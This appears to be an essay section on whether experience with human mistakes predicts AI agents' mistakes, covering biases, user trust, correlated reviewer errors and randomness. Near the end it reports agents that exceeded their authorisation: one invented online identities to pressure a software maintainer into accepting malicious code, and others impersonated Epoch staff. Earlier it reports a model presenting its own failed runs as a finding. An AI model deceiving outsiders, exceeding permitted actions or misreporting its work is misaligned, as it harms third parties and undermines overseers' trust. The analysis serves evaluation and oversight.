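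Biases carry over less reliably. GrammaTech's agent appeared to neglect base rates more than people did, and decoys that distracted people did not distract the models in Horizon3.ai's test. In Kraishan's study of management decisions, framing pushed models in the opposite direction from people. Someone who knew only the human results could not have predicted which effects would be stronger, absent or reversed in a model.

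Defenders can measure such things directly by testing models. From a hundred runs under Erdem's conditions, they can estimate with 95% confidence that GPT-4o-mini starts with the file server between about 73% and 88% of the time. If an attacker uses a different prompt or different software, the true figure could be far outside that range, as the effect of the prompt on spotting honeypots shows. Defenders can reduce this problem by testing several models with a range of prompts and relying on the behavior that stays the same across them.

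Human psychology still matters when a person directs the AI. *Hacking the Hackers* cites Anthropic's account of a spying campaign in which an AI agent carried out 80–90% of the attack by itself. Tests of the model could help defenders predict how it would move through a network, but not which organisations the people behind the campaign would choose to spy on.

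## Can organisations anticipate the mistakes of their own AI agents?

Organisations can partly anticipate which kinds of task their agents will do badly. Experience with human colleagues is a less reliable guide, because a model that does one thing well may fail at something that looks closely related, often without showing doubt. Having a second model check the first helps less than it seems to, since different models often make the same mistakes.

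### Checks that suit people

Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and surgical teams count instruments so they don't leave one inside a patient. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that such checks work because we know what kinds of mistakes people make. People's mistakes cluster at the edges of their knowledge, so someone who makes one calculus mistake will probably make others. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they often know when they don't understand something well enough.

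In a January 2025 essay, Schneier and Sanders argued that language models' mistakes differ from people's. They wrote that the errors come "at seemingly random times", and that a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They added that a model sounds just as confident when it is wrong. They supported these claims with examples rather than measurements.

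Later evidence contradicts the claim that errors don't cluster. In the tests by Bouchari and colleagues, agents failed mostly on a few kinds of web challenge, and METR's agents tended to get the same result each time they repeated a task. But the clusters may not be ones a manager would think of. GPT-4, for example, had more trouble decoding a message when the answer was an unlikely sentence. The clusters also change as models improve. Mollick (2026) finds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Claude Fable 5.2 still does much worse than people at parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or hallucinations (made-up facts), which makes its weaknesses harder to describe.

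Long tasks can affect models in a way that looks a little like tiredness. Their errors tend to become less consistent in longer runs, and the models in Zhao's study did worse even on the first few steps when asked to complete twice as many. A tired person's early work is usually sound, so a manager used to supervising people might check only the end of a long job and miss these early mistakes.

For an AI agent, starting a new session is roughly equivalent to rotating the dealers. This helped Qwen 3.8 Max abandon wrong answers to picture puzzles, but rarely led it to the right ones.

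The essay's claim about confidence is better supported. Models' reasoning usually stays coherent when it fails, and in the comparison with think-aloud records, acknowledgements of limits appeared in their reasoning more often when they were succeeding. The reasoning can still contain signs of an error, such as OLMo-3's more frequent use of "wait" after an arithmetic mistake, but a reviewer who sees only the final answer won't see them.

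### Mistakes that look human

Schneier and Sanders concede that some of the models' odd behaviour is more human than it first appears. Small changes in a question can change a model's answer, as they can in an opinion poll. Models guess familiar place names too often, which Schneier and Sanders compare to the availability bias. Some models retrieve information better from the beginning and end of a long document than from the middle. Some tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on people, but others would not fool anyone.

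Such similarities can mislead someone who expects the details to match. In Kraishan's tests, for example, framing pushed models in the opposite direction from people. A manager who knew about opinion polls would have good reason to try several wordings of an instruction, but could easily mispredict the effect of each. The familiar place names may not reflect the availability bias, since Kraishan found no sign of it in models. A simpler explanation is that models favour likely text, as the cipher results suggest.

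One of the essay's remedies is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different forms, which would annoy a person, and then combine the answers. This helps only with errors that vary from run to run.

### What people expect after a success

Few organisations test a model on everything they might use it for. Someone tries it on a few tasks, likes the results and gives it others that seem similar. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise in this way.

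They begin by distinguishing two ways to score a model:

score on a fixed test = sum of p(x) × t(x)

score in use = sum of h(x) × t(x)

Here t(x) is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is the question's share of the test, and h(x) is its share of the questions people choose to give the model. People choose based on what they have seen the model do, so h(x) can differ between models.

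As a result, a model that scores higher on a test can make more mistakes in use. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn before multivariable. On a test with equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the first model scores 33% and the second 67%. A user who sees that the first model is limited will give it only arithmetic, which it will get right. But a user who has seen the second model do multivariable calculus may trust it with all three kinds of question, and it will then get a third of them wrong.

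Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task to find out how people generalise. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants kept their original estimate. For example, they did not revise their estimates for arithmetic questions after seeing a correct answer about a television sitcom. Participants tended to revise their estimates more often after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

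People's revisions were regular enough that a small language model called BERT could learn to predict them. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, it could tell which was which about 81% of the time. The researchers then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight models. For each question, the score was

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the chance people gave it of being right, and α is how much the user cares about avoiding wrong answers. An α of 1 represents someone who would use the model if it seemed more than 50% likely to be right, and an α of 99 represents someone who would insist on 99%. The researchers rescaled the total so that 1 is a perfect match between beliefs and results.

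For the relaxed user, GPT-4 scored best (0.569) and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored worst (0.466). For the strict user, Alpaca (0.392) scored higher than GPT-4 (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. This may be because a model that gets more questions right gives people more reason to trust it on those it will get wrong.

But 0.013 is a tiny difference, and it depends on BERT's estimates for 500 sampled pairs of questions. The more important result may be that people's expectations fitted every model badly. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model's wrong answers. Scores of 0.38 to 0.39 mean that people would have given each model roughly a 60% chance of answering correctly on questions it got wrong.

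Some of these failures would be surprising in a person. After several players on a football team swapped positions, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out where one player ended up, then failed an almost identical question about another. Mancoridis and colleagues found a similar gap between defining a concept and using it. These models are old, and people now have more experience with AI, so both the models' failures and people's expectations may have changed.

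*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers match people's, researchers too may expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would.

### Slow to change their minds

People's expectations also depend on the order in which they encounter tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI system for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. The system had a fixed accuracy for each task. Participants repeatedly chose whether to accept its output or do the work themselves, and estimated its accuracy.

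The researchers compared these estimates with an ideal rule, which treats a person's starting belief as a number of imagined attempts:

new estimate = (imagined successes + observed successes) ÷ (imagined attempts + observed attempts)

Suppose someone starts with a belief equivalent to having seen 7 successes in 10 attempts, then sees the system succeed in 4 of the next 10. The ideal estimate falls from 70% to 11 ÷ 20, or 55%. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but by about half the ideal amount, so this person would end up at about 62.5%.

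Beliefs about the system's accuracy also carried over to the next task. For every 10 points higher someone rated the system at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished the grammar task believing the system was 90% accurate would start the travel-planning task with an estimate 9 to 12 points higher than someone who finished at 60%.

Biswas and colleagues think a rational user would judge an AI system afresh on each task. That is too strict, because a system that does well at one task may be more likely to do well at another, so some carry-over is sensible. Users' slowness to update their judgments is a more serious problem for an organisation. People could keep trusting an agent because of its early successes long after it has moved on to work it does badly.

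### How recent models fall short at real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it sets for employees. In its October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

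The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. Fable 5.1, for instance, had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Someone who had seen only its basic charts might well have trusted it with the harder design.

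In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careless junior researcher might do the same. But the report would read like a genuine result, and only someone who checked the experiment's setup would find the fault.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, summarise their answer as "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". They asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement of the paper's technique, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

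Newer models did not solve the problem. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A company relying on that index would not have foreseen the difference.

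Hong also found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The models in the think-aloud comparison had similar weaknesses, often starting on a solution before identifying the relevant details. A manager can plan for these weaknesses by having a person choose the question and decide which results matter. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to review its own work is a poor way to catch these problems.

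### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

The obvious alternative is to have a different model do the review. How much this helps depends on whether the two models miss the same things. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 10% of faults. Then

share of faults that both miss = 0.1 × c

where c is the share of the first reviewer's missed faults that the second also misses. Out of 1,000 faults, the first reviewer misses 100. If the second reviewer's mistakes are independent, it misses 10 of those, so 1% of all faults get through. If it misses exactly the same faults, all 100 get through, which is 10%, and the second review has achieved nothing.

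Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice tests. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to agree more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

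The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often one model fails when the other does and can't be used as a value for c. It also doesn't show that models are more alike than people, who tend to give the same wrong answer too, as in the bat-and-ball problem. Mistakes in the official answers could also explain part of the pattern, because two models that both gave the true answer would be marked wrong. This would affect the most accurate models most, since they make fewer real mistakes.

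Even so, the agreement matters when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This overrated models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers counted as correct if they matched the key. It underrated stronger models because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

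A company can estimate c for its own reviewers by planting faults. If the first reviewer misses 100 of 1,000 planted faults and the second misses 40 of those, c is 0.4, and about 4% of similar faults will get past both. The company could use the same test to check whether a person is a better second reviewer than another model. A person could plausibly be better, since professionals and agents missed different flaws on the university network. But a person who relies on the model's suggestions may start to miss the same faults.

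### Randomness in repeatable processes

In September 2026, the security researcher Thomas Dullien raised another difficulty: language models bring randomness into workflows built on repeatable results. When a bug appears every time, a programmer can check a fix by running the program again. But if an agent gets a step wrong in one run out of ten, the next run after an attempted fix will succeed 90% of the time even if the fix did nothing. The programmer would need 29 successes in a row before the chance of seeing them with a useless fix fell below 5%.

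da Silveira, Vega Centeno Olivera and colleagues, in *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, make a similar point about research. They warn that this randomness threatens the validity of experiments and recommend treating it as something to measure.

Small failure rates also add up. If an agent completes each step of a ten-step process correctly 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole process will succeed only about 60% of the time. People are inconsistent too, as the fingerprint examiners were, but a manager would hardly expect work to pass through ten people without anyone checking it. Automated processes often have no such checks, because the programs that used to do the work gave the same result every time.

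### An agent that invented people

The mistakes so far concern the quality of an agent's work, but an agent can also do something that nobody authorised. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise during which some agents acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

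AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, but it says it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity. Whether knowledge of human conduct would have helped depends on which people the agents are compared with. Human attackers often pretend to be someone else, so anyone who thought of the agent as an attacker could have listed false identities among the things to watch for. A professional tester would be a more natural comparison for an agent taking part in an exercise, and a professional would normally have a job and a reputation to lose by deceiving a stranger. AISI had not told the agents to avoid such deception. It says the need for such instructions had not previously been clear for models trained to behave as their developers intend.

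The agent's task was probably a better guide to its behaviour than either comparison. AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete the exercise, which was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Someone who asked what an agent with internet access could do in that position might have thought that it could approach people outside the exercise. But the mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes did the same thing even when they had the instructions they needed.

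It also wouldn't have shown how often to expect the behaviour. AISI found unauthorised actions in only 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. If every run had carried the same independent risk, a trial of five runs would have included no unauthorised actions about 65% of the time. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left messages that later agents found and used.

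AISI does not yet know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. This affects the comparison with people, because a person who thought the maintainer was a character in a game might also have lied without hesitation.

A known incident can be a more direct guide to the next one than any analogy with people. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October 2026, agents in another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff, but did not reach any private data. An organisation that knew about the July incident would have had reason to watch for impersonation.

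In the July incident, ordinary precautions against human attackers limited the damage. The maintainer examined the proposed code and rejected it, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI adds that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert rather than on any technical barrier.
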